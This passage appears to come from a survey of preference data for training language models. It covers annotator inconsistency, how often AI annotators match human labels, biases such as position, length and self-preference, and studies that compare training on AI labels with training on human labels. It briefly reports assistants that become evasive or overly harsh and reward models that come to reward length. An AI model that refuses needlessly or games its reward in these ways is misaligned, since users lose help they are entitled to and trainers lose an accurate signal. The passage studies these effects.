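The cases also don't show that people are least consistent about values, which is the main concern in the paper. Of the 44 cases, 26 are greetings, thanks or factual questions, and only four are questions about values. All 18 generic exchanges counted as non-attitudes, but this is nearly true by definition, because the researchers had decided that nobody could plausibly have a preference about a greeting.

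Some features of PRISM may have made its ratings less stable. After the opening turn, participants saw two replies from the same model side by side, so some "repeats" may be identical replies that a participant rated at the same moment. Other repeats may have followed different conversations. Kirk and colleagues, who built PRISM, acknowledge that scoring on a scale is more demanding than choosing and makes an individual's ratings noisier. They also hid the numeric scores from participants, who therefore couldn't check their earlier ones.

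A person's choices between responses can be more stable than their scores. Suppose someone rates response A at 90 and response B at 70, then a week later rates A at 70 and B at 50. Both scores have dropped by 20 points and would count as inconsistent, but the person prefers A both times. Reward models usually train only on that preference.

### The same request in different words

All 673 PluriHarms comparisons come from seven pairs of prompts, each rated by 90 to 100 people. The similarity threshold of 0.7 is a particular problem here because similar prompts may be versions of one request, written to differ in harm. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two.

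Ghafouri and colleagues decided that people should rate the two prompts differently in four of the seven pairs. In one of these pairs, one prompt asks how a school records grades and the other asks what personal details it keeps about pupils. A more detailed analysis in the paper treats a difference of more than 15 points as correct if the more harmful prompt got the higher rating. This happened 106 times, and all 106 are among the 240 inconsistencies in the table. Without them, the inconsistency rate falls from 35.7% to about 20%.

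The other three pairs are a better test of the effect of wording because the researchers considered the prompts in each pair equivalent. Annotators' two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of these comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request worded differently.

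The effect of wording differed between pairs. On the reactor pair, 24% of people changed their rating by more than 30 points, and the average was 80 for one wording and 65 for the other, which looks like bias. The changes look like noise on a pair about finding security flaws in an app, where 22% changed their rating by that much, but in both directions, and the averages were 48 and 49.

One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and others might disagree. In the reactor pair, the request with the lower average rating mentions maximising power output, which could sound like an engineering question to someone who knows little about reactors. In the remaining pair, one question is about which degrees are common among senior executives at Goldman Sachs, and the other is about where its chief executive studied. The questions differ, but both are harmless, and only 5% of people rated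 them more than 30 points apart.

### What happens without the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts and shifts average ratings by 13.2 points. Here they measure inconsistency differently. They take a person's ratings of prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, and compare how much they vary with that person's ratings of random prompts:

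inconsistency ratio = variance within the theme / expected variance for the same number of random prompts

An annotator who gives every prompt about self-harm a 90 has a ratio of zero on that theme. One who gives 20 to a question about avoiding the risks and 90 to a request for methods has a higher ratio, even though the distinction is sensible. Annotators may therefore score worse on this measure because they read closely. Those who treat a whole subject as dangerous will look both strict and consistent, which could also explain why annotators with low ratios gave higher harm ratings on average.

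The headline figures also seem too high. The 13.2 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6. The flipped verdicts come from simulated panels of five annotators. Verdicts changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. The published figure of 18.7% appears to add these two results, for a total of 28 prompts.

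PluriHarms deliberately includes many borderline prompts, on which verdicts flip easily, and a flipped verdict isn't necessarily a better one. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators in this way would improve a reward model.

### Inattention and ordinary noise

The researchers found that these inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear-cut items, and that they varied with wording and subject. They cite this in reply to the objection that careless clicking could explain many of the inconsistencies. In PluriHarms, traits such as age, education and politics predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so developers couldn't remove it by screening annotators for those traits.

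This reply only partly answers the objection. Passing an attention check shows that a participant was paying attention at that moment, but even a careful participant might put little thought into rating a greeting. Scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same "Hello" could just as easily come from carelessness as from having no attitude toward it.

Another objection is that better statistical models could account for the inconsistency, for example by giving each annotator a reliability number. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models could fit the data, but argue that different problems need different remedies: developers should drop non-attitudes, find better ways to ask about constructed preferences, and fix forms that confuse people. This is a good argument even if some of the 44 classifications are wrong, because a developer can't tell from a low reliability number whether to replace the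 annotator or rewrite the question. Their other argument, that the inconsistency differs from ordinary noise because inconsistent annotators lean towards lenient ratings, is weaker because it relies on the inconsistency ratio.

### Choosing again after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested actual choices between responses. Its participants supplied questions from their ChatGPT histories. For each question, a language model wrote one response using facts about the participant and one without those facts, and the participant chose between them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

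| Original choice | Preferred the same response again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Participants could also answer "about the same", and switching to this answer counted as a change. They used it for 18% of the main study's judgements. At that rate, people answering at random would have repeated their choice about 41% of the time, so even the slight preferences were probably better than guesses.

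The overall figure is based on only 75 comparisons. Its 95% interval runs from about 57% to 77%, and it should be wider because the comparisons come from only ten people. The gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless left slight preferences out when they tested their reward model, which reduced 673 choices to 291. The remaining choices are probably more reliable, but they are a poor test of how the model handles close calls.

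The researchers also describe their model's accuracy of 72.8% as approaching the 73.9% consistency of strong preferences, but 73.9% isn't necessarily the most a model could achieve. If participants pick their usual response 85% of the time, they will make the same choice twice about 74% of the time, and a model that always predicts the usual response will be right 85% of the time. The maximum could be anywhere from 74% to 85%, depending on whether the inconsistency is concentrated in a few pairs or spread evenly over all of them.

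Ordinary annotators might be more or less consistent than these participants. The participants judged answers to their own questions, and the researchers picked pairs with substantial differences, both of which should make repeat labels more likely to agree. But the participants' needs may have changed between the two labels. One had asked when to work on a presentation due the next day, and that advice would no longer have mattered three days later.

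The students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study agreed with their own earlier labels only slightly more than they agreed with each other. This suggests that much of the disagreement between people comes from each person's own inconsistency, although switching from scoring responses to choosing between them may also have changed the students' labels.

People may not keep track of which response they chose. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 participants picked the better of two AI responses, and the researchers sometimes swapped the chosen response for the other one afterwards. Participants noticed only 9% of 200 swaps. Some who missed a swap gave reasons that fitted the response they had rejected. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so failing to notice a swap doesn't mean that they had no preference. The result makes written justifications, such as those NVIDIA collected,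 less trustworthy as a record of why someone chose a response.

### What guidelines can and cannot fix

Guidelines can reduce inconsistency caused by a vague question. "Helpful" can mean informative, emotionally supportive or easy to act on, and an annotator may have a different meaning in mind when labeling the same item again. Guidelines can specify which meaning to use, or split the question into separate ones about accuracy, completeness and clarity.

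Annotators also need a way to say they have no preference, which HelpSteer3-Preference lacked. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend offering an "unsure" option and not penalizing annotators for using it. If many annotators choose it for the same item, the item may be ambiguous or the criteria unclear.

They suggest measuring the remaining inconsistency by repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with a minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. At least 20 other items should separate each repeat from the original, and the repeat should preferably come in a different session. Twenty repeats are enough to identify someone who answers almost at random but too few to rank careful annotators, because an annotator whose true consistency is 75% could easily score anywhere from 55% to 95%. With 100 annotators, the combined 2,000 repeats would give the project's overall consistency to within about two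 percentage points.

Guidelines can make annotators' answers repeatable even when the annotators have no preference. Annotators who follow a rule to pick the shorter response in a tie will pick it again when they see the same pair days later, though they still don't prefer it.

Repeating items also doesn't reveal that annotators understand the guidelines differently. Anna and Ben, who read "complete" differently, would each repeat their original choice of answer about boiling an egg on a retest. The developer would have to ask them how they read the word to find out why they disagree.

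## How closely AI labels match human labels

Developers usually test an AI annotator by its match rate, the share of pairs on which it picks the same response as a human annotator. Google researchers reported a 78% match rate on summaries with a 2023 model, slightly above the rate at which people had agreed with one another. More recent studies report rates from about 66% across a broad mix of preference data to above 90% in some medical tasks. The rate depends on whose labels the researchers used, which pairs they kept and how they counted ties, so a high rate alone doesn't show that AI labels are as good as human ones.

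### From a prompt to a label

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) give the AI annotator a prompt that contains instructions, sometimes a few solved examples, the user's text and two numbered responses, and ends with words such as "Preferred Response=". The annotator is an ordinary language model, so it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The researchers use only the probabilities of "1" and "2".

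In the example about boiling an egg, the short answer A is number 1 and the longer answer B is number 2. If the model gives "1" a probability of 60% and "2" a probability of 15%, dividing each by their sum gives A 80% and B 20%. The order of the answers can affect the result, so the researchers run the prompt again with B first. If A gets 36% this time, averaging the two runs gives a label of 58% for A and 42% for B.

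A reward model can train on these percentages directly. The penalty for this pair becomes

−0.58 log σ(r_A − r_B) − 0.42 log σ(r_B − r_A)

which is smallest when A leads by about 0.32 points. With a plain "A wins" label, the penalty would keep falling as the lead grew. The percentages show how likely the model found each token, and they needn't equal the share of people who would choose A.

The AI annotator can also reason before it chooses. Lee and colleagues first ask it to consider the coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality of two summaries and explain which is better. They then add its explanation to the prompt and ask for the choice as before.

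### PaLM 2's match rates

Lee and colleagues tested the procedure with PaLM 2, a family of Google models from 2023. They compared its labels with OpenAI's human labels for summaries and with the helpfulness and harmlessness labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, using 3,000 to 4,000 pairs for each task. The table shows how often the largest model matched the human label with different prompts.

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
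|---|---|---|---|
| Short question | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short question, two solved examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Short question, reasoning first | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed instructions | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed instructions, reasoning first | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

The best prompt beat the short question by 1.9 points on summaries, 1.3 on helpfulness and 2.7 on harmlessness. (The paper's text gives the last gain as 1.7, which doesn't match its table.) These gains are slightly overstated, because the researchers picked the best of ten or eleven prompts using the same pairs they used to measure the gains.

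Giving the model detailed instructions, similar to those human annotators receive, raised its agreement with human labels by 1.3 points on summaries and 0.7 on harmlessness but lowered it by 0.2 on helpfulness. Lee and colleagues suggest that the instructions helped more with summaries because summaries are more complex to judge. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's annotators, who labeled the summaries, had learned written criteria that a prompt can pass on to a model. Anthropic's crowdworkers mostly followed their own idea of "helpful", so no instructions could describe the standard behind their labels.

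Solved examples made AI labels match human labels better on harmlessness and slightly worse on the other two tasks. Adding eight of them to the detailed instructions lowered the match on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8%. Averaging over several sampled explanations also lowered the match.

Model size affected agreement with human labels far more than prompt wording did. On summaries, the largest PaLM 2 model agreed with people 78.0% of the time, the next size down 73.8%, and the smallest 62.7%, where chance agreement is 50%. Researchers still use the same three tasks with newer models as annotators. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026), for example, used Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Qwen3-32B.

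### Is 78% as good as a person?

Lee and colleagues compare their 78% with the 73–77% agreement in OpenAI's summarisation project and conclude that the AI annotator performs well in absolute terms. The independent-error formula seems to put it ahead of people. If a person errs on a share e of pairs and the AI annotator on a share f, the match rate m satisfies

2m − 1 = (1 − 2e)(1 − 2f)

When two people agree 75% of the time, each errs on about 15% of pairs. If an AI annotator then matches human labels 78% of the time, this implies that it errs on about 10%.

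However, the human and AI figures come from different sets of pairs. For summaries, Lee and colleagues kept only pairs on which the human annotator had strongly preferred one response. People probably agree more often on those pairs than on the full set, just as OpenAI's researchers agreed more often on easy pairs than on hard ones. A fair comparison needs the human agreement rate on the pairs that passed the filter, and the result depends heavily on what that rate is:

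| Human agreement on the filtered pairs | Error rate, one person | Error rate, AI annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 15% | 10% |
| 78% | 13% | 13% |
| 80% | 11% | 14% |
| 85% | 8% | 17% |

PaLM 2 is more accurate than one person if human agreement on these pairs is below 78% and less accurate if agreement is higher, so the experiment doesn't show that the model labelled summaries as well as a person.

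The dialogue tasks had no such filter. PaLM 2 matched Anthropic's crowdworkers on up to 69% of helpfulness pairs, while Anthropic's own researchers had matched them on about 63% in a separate check. Perhaps the model judged the replies better than the researchers did. It may also have shared the crowdworkers' weaknesses, such as a liking for replies with broken web links, which would raise the match rate without making either set of labels more accurate.

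### Experts and outside annotators

The match rate also depends on which people supply the human labels. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared two groups of annotators on 209 pairs of responses from Baichuan2-13B, a Chinese language model. One group was highly educated staff who had completed several rounds of training, and the other was hired from the general public. Both could call a pair a tie. The groups gave the same label on 70% of pairs and chose opposite winners on only 4.5%. On the rest, one group chose a winner and the other called a tie.

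The researchers then had an AI pipeline based mainly on GPT-4 label 85 pairs. It matched the trained staff on 64% of them and the outside annotators on 44%. Neither rate estimates agreement on ordinary pairs, because the team chose these pairs mainly for the disagreement between the two human groups. This choice also widens the gap between the two rates, since no annotator can match both groups on a pair where they disagree. With only 85 pairs, each rate could easily be off by ten points.

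The main text of the paper compares GPT-4's 64% agreement with the experts to the outside annotators' 70%. This comparison is biased against GPT-4, because the 70% covers all 209 pairs and the 64% covers mostly disputed ones.

*What Users Cannot See* (2026) found a similar pattern with newer models. Two clinically trained experts rated whether emotional support soothed, reframed or endorsed. Agreement with the average of their ratings was κ = 0.63 to 0.72 for a Qwen and a Claude model, compared with 0.41 to 0.53 for the average of the lay raters.

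These figures don't show that the models rated as well as an expert, because the average of two experts is easier to match than either expert alone. If κ behaves like a correlation r, a third expert as good as the first two would agree with their average at a κ of r√(2/(1 + r)). The two experts agreed with each other at a κ of 0.80 for soothing, so a third expert should reach about 0.84, well above either model's score. For endorsing, the experts' κ was 0.40, so a third expert should reach only about 0.48, and the models reached 0.63 and 0.65. But the experts rated just 60 items, and the interval around the 0.40 runs from 0.04 to 0.64.

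In both studies, the AI annotators' labels were closer to those of trained experts than to those of the public. That suits developers who want expert judgement but is a drawback for those who want to know what ordinary users like.

### Position, length and self-preference

An AI annotator chooses between two responses according to whether "1" or "2" is the more likely next token. A model may favor one of these tokens regardless of what the responses contain, which causes position bias. When the responses seem about equally good, this bias decides the label.

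Lee and colleagues measured position bias in three sizes of PaLM 2 by swapping the order of two summaries and counting how often the model chose the same position both times. The largest model did so on 18% of pairs, the middle one on 21%, and the smallest on 56%. On those pairs, the largest model nearly always favoured the summary shown first, and the other two nearly always the one shown second.

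Averaging the results from both orders cancels a position bias of constant strength. In the egg example, the model chose whichever answer came first, yet the average still favoured A. But averaging cannot create a preference when the model finds no difference between the responses. If the averaged label were no better than a coin toss on the pairs where position decided the choice, PaLM 2's match rate on the remaining pairs would be 84% for the largest model, 80% for the middle one and 79% for the smallest. On this assumption, position bias explains most of the smallest model's shortfall. The true share is probably lower, since averaging recovers some information and the pairs that position decides are likely to be hard anyway.

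Very small models can still have position bias. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 AI judges with between 0.8 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, and excluded Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-2B from part of the analysis because their position bias was severe.

Length bias probably arises because a longer response gives an annotator more points to credit, while padding is less noticeable than an omission. In one of Cao and colleagues' test pairs, both responses explain why a second batch of pancakes browns faster. The shorter response says that the pan is already hot, and the longer one also covers leftover batter or oil and the type of pan. All 21 judges found the longer response deeper, and 18 found the shorter one more concise. The reference label favours the longer response, but an annotator that always rewards depth would also choose the longer one for a user who wanted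 a single sentence.

The same study measured how verbosity relates to the reference labels in different datasets. The preferred responses tended to be the more verbose ones in Nectar, whose labels come from an AI model, and the less verbose ones in PPE Best-of-K, whose labels come from benchmark tests. An annotator with a fixed preference for long responses would therefore match the labels better on Nectar than on PPE Best-of-K. The comparison doesn't separate the bias from real differences in quality.

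Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own writing over text by people or other models. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, cite earlier work that links it to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a model to predict. A perplexity of 1 means the model predicts every token with certainty, and a perplexity of 7 means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Models tend to favour text with low perplexity, and their own text has the lowest of all:

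| Median perplexity for | Own text | Other models' text | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.32 | 2.60 | 7.04 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.21 | 2.11 | 5.44 |

These numbers support the proposed mechanism, but they don't measure how often the bias changes a label. A model may also favour its own response because that response is better, so a test of self-preference has to account for quality. Length can add to self-preference. In Schaffelder and Gatt's data, models' answers were about three times as long as the human answers, so an annotator that favoured both length and familiar phrasing would tend to reject the human text on both grounds. Further training reduced self-preference, most when the training text came from people and least when it came from a single model.

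*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists common remedies for bias in AI judges, such as randomising the order of responses, hiding which model wrote each one, controlling length, and combining several runs or judges. Each remedy works on only some biases. Hiding a model's name doesn't change its phrasing, so the text is just as predictable to the judge. A panel of different models can reduce self-preference, but not a shared bias towards long answers.

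### Match rates for current models

The broadest recent figure comes from Cao and colleagues, whose 21 judges matched the reference label 66.5% of the time on average across 17 datasets. Only nine of the datasets have human labels (two have AI labels and six have labels from benchmarks), so the average only partly measures agreement with humans. It also includes some very weak judges. Among the four judges the researchers examined most closely, the rate ranged from 63.8% for Qwen3.5-4B to 70.8% for Qwen3.5-27B.

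Better prompts still help only a little. For each of these four judges and each dataset, the researchers found the six qualities that best predicted the reference labels and listed them in the prompt as criteria. This raised the match rate by 1.2 to 3.0 points, similar to the gains with PaLM 2.

AI labels don't necessarily match human labels more closely on objective questions than on matters of taste, since AI annotators can disagree even when a question has a right answer. Cao and colleagues measured how often at least a third of the judges that chose a winner picked the less popular response. This happened on 7.7% of pairs in RewardBench, a general collection of test pairs, and 43.1% in IF-RewardBench, which tests whether responses follow instructions. Both datasets have benchmark labels. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate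 only 64% of the time, compared with 92% for which was more harmful. Part of this gap comes from looking only at cases where the judges chose different winners, since disputes over facts are a common reason for doing so.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior – and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) concludes that, on subjective questions, well-prompted AI judges agree with people at least as well as people agree with one another. It relies largely on studies from 2023 and 2024, but a small experiment with a newer model is consistent with this conclusion. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), GPT-5.5 and human experts compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports, with five experts for each pair. The model agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time.

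An AI judge can match experts more often than they match each other without having better judgement. Suppose that 70% of experts prefer one report in each pair and 30% prefer the other, purely as a matter of taste. Two experts will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but an AI judge that always picks the more popular report will match a random expert 70% of the time. The figures in the experiment are almost the same. With only ten pairs, the 95% interval for the model's match rate (54% to 80%) also includes the experts' own agreement rate of 58%.

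Results in specialist fields vary even more. The studies in the table use different measures, and in most of them the AI judge rated or classified single outputs rather than choosing between two responses.

| Field | Sample | AI judges compared with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 13 studies | Median agreement 83% (range 66–96%) |
| Appeal judgments | 50 cases | κ = 0.45 |
| Explanations of human-rights rulings | 30 documents | κ of 0.2 to 0.4 at best |
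| Plans for scientific experiments | 60 plans | Correlations of 0.41 and 0.54 |

The medical figures come from Li and colleagues' healthcare review, which covers studies up to February 2026. The most common judge in those studies was GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so current models may do better. Agreement rates also depend heavily on how a match is defined. One judge in the review agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items, but with the majority of experts on 51%.

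In law, *AppellateGen* (2026) describes its κ of 0.45 as substantial, though that is moderate on the usual scale. The AI judge's correlations with the four legal experts ranged from 0.45 for consistency with the facts to 0.77 for consistency with the verdict. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) had a single expert assess explanations of human-rights rulings and warns that its agreement scores are unreliable, partly because the models often disagreed with one another on the same document. For plans of scientific experiments, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.73 between its two experts. This is higher than either expert's correlation with the AI judge, but the intervals overlap.

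How ties are counted can change an agreement rate more than using a better model does. In *MindTailor* (2026), three AI judges, compared two at a time, agreed on 66–76% of items when a tie counted as a label, and on 82–91% of items where neither judge called a tie. The paper cites a 2023 study in which human agreement rose similarly, from about 63% to 81%. Comparing an AI match rate that excludes ties with a human agreement rate that includes them would make the AI annotator look far better than people when it may be no better.

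Raw percentages also include agreement that would occur by chance. The AI judges in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) agreed with one another on 78% of subjective comparisons, but their average κ, which corrects for chance, was only 0.39. The gap is probably partly because some comparisons paired a strong model with a much weaker one, which made the winner easy to guess.

### What a match rate leaves open

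Even a precise match rate doesn't show who is right when the labels differ. Suppose a person and an AI annotator agree on 78 of 100 pairs that all have a right answer. Very different error rates fit that result:

| | Both right | Only the AI wrong | Only the person wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person is always right | 78 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| The AI is always right | 78 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
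| They share many mistakes | 58 | 11 | 11 | 20 |

In the last row, each of them errs on 31 pairs, but 20 of those mistakes are shared and so count as matches. Adding more AI annotators wouldn't settle which labels are correct. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which compares AI judges of a dental hygiene chatbot, therefore proposes an expert check, but acknowledges that the expert may be wrong too. On factual questions, a developer can check the disputed pairs against outside evidence, and should also check some of the pairs on which both sides agree, because those can include shared mistakes.

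Contested items may have no right answer, and then it matters whose preference the AI annotator reproduces. To study this, Cao and colleagues asked their judges which response they preferred overall and, separately, which had more of each of 87 qualities, such as clarity or detail. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the single-quality comparisons. This figure excludes the two judges with severe position bias and any comparison on which a judge changed its answer when the order of the responses changed. Seven people who judged 21 disputed pairs also agreed more often on the qualities (93%) than on the winner (58%).

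In one example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout answers. All 19 rated answer B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight rated answer A more insightful. The judges mostly agreed on the answers' features but differed on which should count for more.

The researchers estimated these priorities by predicting each judge's overall choice from its verdicts on the qualities:

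P(A chosen) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d records which response has more of a quality, each w is the weight of that quality, and b is a constant. The weights were stable when the researchers fitted them to different halves of the data, but they differed between judges. Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while the older Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. A developer who replaces one judge with the other therefore changes how much each quality counts in the labels, even if both judges match human labels equally often.

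An average match rate can also hide poor agreement with a smaller group of annotators. If 80% of the human annotators belong to a group that the AI matches 80% of the time, and the other 20% belong to a group that it matches 50% of the time, the overall rate is 74%, even though the AI labels are no better than chance for the smaller group.

Developers can change an AI annotator's priorities without retraining it. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's verdicts on the qualities and fitted new weights to the reference labels of each dataset. On pairs held back for testing, the average match rate rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Part of the gap between AI and human labels therefore comes from weighing the same qualities differently. As few as 256 labels per dataset raised the match rate of the four closely studied judges by 1.7 to 4.1 points. Those labels have to come from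 the people whose priorities the developer wants to reproduce, because the method fits the weights to whichever labels it receives.

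## What happens when models are trained on each kind of label

Two AI annotators that match human labels equally often can produce very different assistants. Suppose each disagrees with people on 20% of pairs, and the people are always right. The first annotator's mistakes are random. Its labels favor the better response 80% of the time, so a reward model trained on them learns score differences that are too small (about 1.4 points, even on obvious pairs) but still ranks the responses correctly. The second annotator makes all its mistakes on pairs where the worse response is longer. A reward model trained on its labels can learn to reward length, and will then repeat the mistakes on new pairs.

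Reinforcement learning amplifies a consistent bias in the labels, such as a preference for longer responses, because the assistant writes new responses and training reinforces the ones that score highest. If length raises the score, the responses keep growing, eventually beyond the length of anything the annotator compared. Random mistakes don't push the assistant in any consistent direction. Training an assistant on each set of labels can therefore distinguish a biased annotator from one who makes random mistakes, which a match rate can't do.

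The cleanest experiments keep the prompts and responses the same and change only the labels. Several of the best-known ones also changed other things.

### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. The work was done at Anthropic, and many of the researchers had also worked on HH-RLHF.

The researchers began with an assistant trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts that crowdworkers had written to provoke harmful replies. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the assistant recommended an app. They then had the model criticise its reply according to a written principle and rewrite it. The new reply called the hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on many of these rewritten replies.

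This new model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt. A separate language model, the feedback model, then chose between them, given the conversation and one of 16 principles drawn at random. One principle was to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The probabilities the feedback model assigned to the two responses became the label. The researchers combined 182,831 of these AI comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained one reward model on all of them, and used it for reinforcement learning.

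Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human harmlessness labels, with little loss of helpfulness. It also explained its objections to harmful requests, while the older assistant often gave replies such as "I can't answer that".

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. The assistant trained on AI labels started from the model fine-tuned on rewritten replies, while the other started from a plain pretrained model. The instructions to crowdworkers also changed between the older labelling and the new evaluation. The earlier crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two replies, which probably led the labels to favour evasive replies. In the evaluation, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer a reasoned reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless.

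Training seems to have amplified this bias in the human labels. The assistant trained on them scored worse on harmlessness in the later stages, and Bai and colleagues suspect that it was becoming more evasive. But it kept improving on a separate measure, which predicted how harmful crowdworkers would find each conversation.

Too much training on the AI labels made the assistant overly harsh, or led it to add phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to provocative prompts. The researchers reworded some principles to discourage overreaction. When the feedback model reasoned before choosing, the probabilities it gave as labels were close to 0 or 100%, so the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model matches a 99% label by scoring the preferred response 4.6 points higher than the other, and a 60% label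 by scoring it only 0.4 points higher. The limit doesn't change which response is preferred, but it reduces how much the assistant can gain by exaggerating the qualities that made that response preferred.

### The same pairs with different labels

Lee and colleagues compared the two kinds of label more directly. For each of their three tasks, they trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on PaLM 2's labels for the same dataset, then used each to train a copy of the same assistant. The largest PaLM 2 model supplied the AI labels, while the assistants and reward models were all versions of the smallest. The two setups also differed slightly on summaries, where the reward models started from different versions of that small model.

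People then compared the assistants with each other and with the baseline (the same model before reinforcement learning). They ranked summaries and helpful replies without ties. In the harmlessness task, they judged separately whether each reply was harmless. Three people judged each of about 2,000 sets of responses.

| Result | Raw | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI labels beat baseline | 71% | 59% |
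| Summaries: human labels beat baseline | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI labels beat human labels | 50% | 47% |
| Helpfulness: AI labels beat baseline | 63% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: human labels beat baseline | 64% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: AI labels beat human labels | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless replies: baseline | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless replies: human labels | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless replies: AI labels | 88% | 91% |

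Researchers found no significant difference between models trained on human labels and models trained on AI labels, on either summaries or helpfulness. They could have missed a small difference. If a comparison used 500 prompts, for example, its margin of error would be about four points either way.

The adjusted column estimates what would have happened if the responses had been equally long. Training on human labels and training on AI labels both led to longer summaries, a little over 160 characters compared with 132 for the baseline. More than half of the trained assistants' advantage over the baseline disappears after the adjustment.

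Training on AI labels produced clearly better results on harmlessness than training on human labels, but the human labels were a weak baseline because they came from Anthropic's loosely guided crowdworkers. On summarization, AI labels tied with human labels that OpenAI had collected more carefully. The harmless rate also doesn't measure usefulness, so an assistant that refused every request would score 100%.

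Reward models trained on human labels predicted held-out human labels more accurately than those trained on AI labels in all three tasks: 79.3% against 74.2% on summaries, 76.0% against 67.8% on helpfulness, and 72.1% against 69.7% on harmlessness. Yet the assistants trained with them were no better on the first two tasks and worse on harmlessness. The accuracy test favours human labels because the held-out labels come from the same kind of annotators as the training labels, so a reward model scores higher for predicting those annotators' mistakes as well as their good judgements.

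*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the AI's preferences and people's. By that definition, PaLM 2's harmlessness labels were biased, although people judged the assistant trained on them to be more harmless.

Poor AI labels also worked surprisingly well. Lee and colleagues had the smallest PaLM 2 model label the summaries, despite its low match rate and strong position bias. People preferred the resulting assistant to the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the largest model supplied the labels. After the length adjustment, both figures were 59%.

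The type of mistake may explain this. A reward model scores each response on its own, without information about whether it came first or second. If the order was random, position bias only adds noise to the labels, and the model can't learn it. The model can learn a length bias, however, because it can detect the length of each response.

More accurate labels may still help. The researchers trained two assistants on labels from different prompts. The first assistant's labels matched people's preferences 76.1% of the time, and the second's 78.0%. People preferred the second assistant's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after the length adjustment, but its reward model was less accurate on held-out human labels (74.2% against 77.9%). With only two assistants, either result could be due to chance, and the researchers call for more experiments.

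### Mixing the two kinds of label

In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling with a current model, Gemini 3 Flash, using 155,577 preferences from users of Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Its labels matched the users' choices 68.1% of the time. Reward models trained on a mixture of the two sources did better than those trained on either alone, provided that the researchers weighted each example suitably.

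One method learns a weight for each training example from a small, trusted set of preferences. It trains a reward model, measures the model's error on the trusted set, and calculates how that error would change if each training example counted slightly more or less. Examples that reduce the error gain weight, and examples that increase it lose weight. The trusted set therefore determines which labels count as good, and a bias in it would carry over to the weights.

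The same study suggests that human labels should not all be treated alike. One trusted set covered science, mathematics and coding, with labels from qualified people or automatic checks of the answer. Weighting the Arena users' labels reduced the error on held-out pairs of this kind by 15%, to 0.578. The error without weighting was therefore about 0.68, barely better than the 0.69 that a model would get by giving every response a 50% chance of being the better one. Although the reward model was very small, with half a billion parameters, and a few confident mistakes can inflate the error, it learned little of use about technical questions from more than 150,000 human labels.

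Mixing human and AI labels without learned weights has been less successful. Lee and colleagues added PaLM 2's labels to OpenAI's human labels for summaries. The resulting assistant beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, but the difference wasn't significant.

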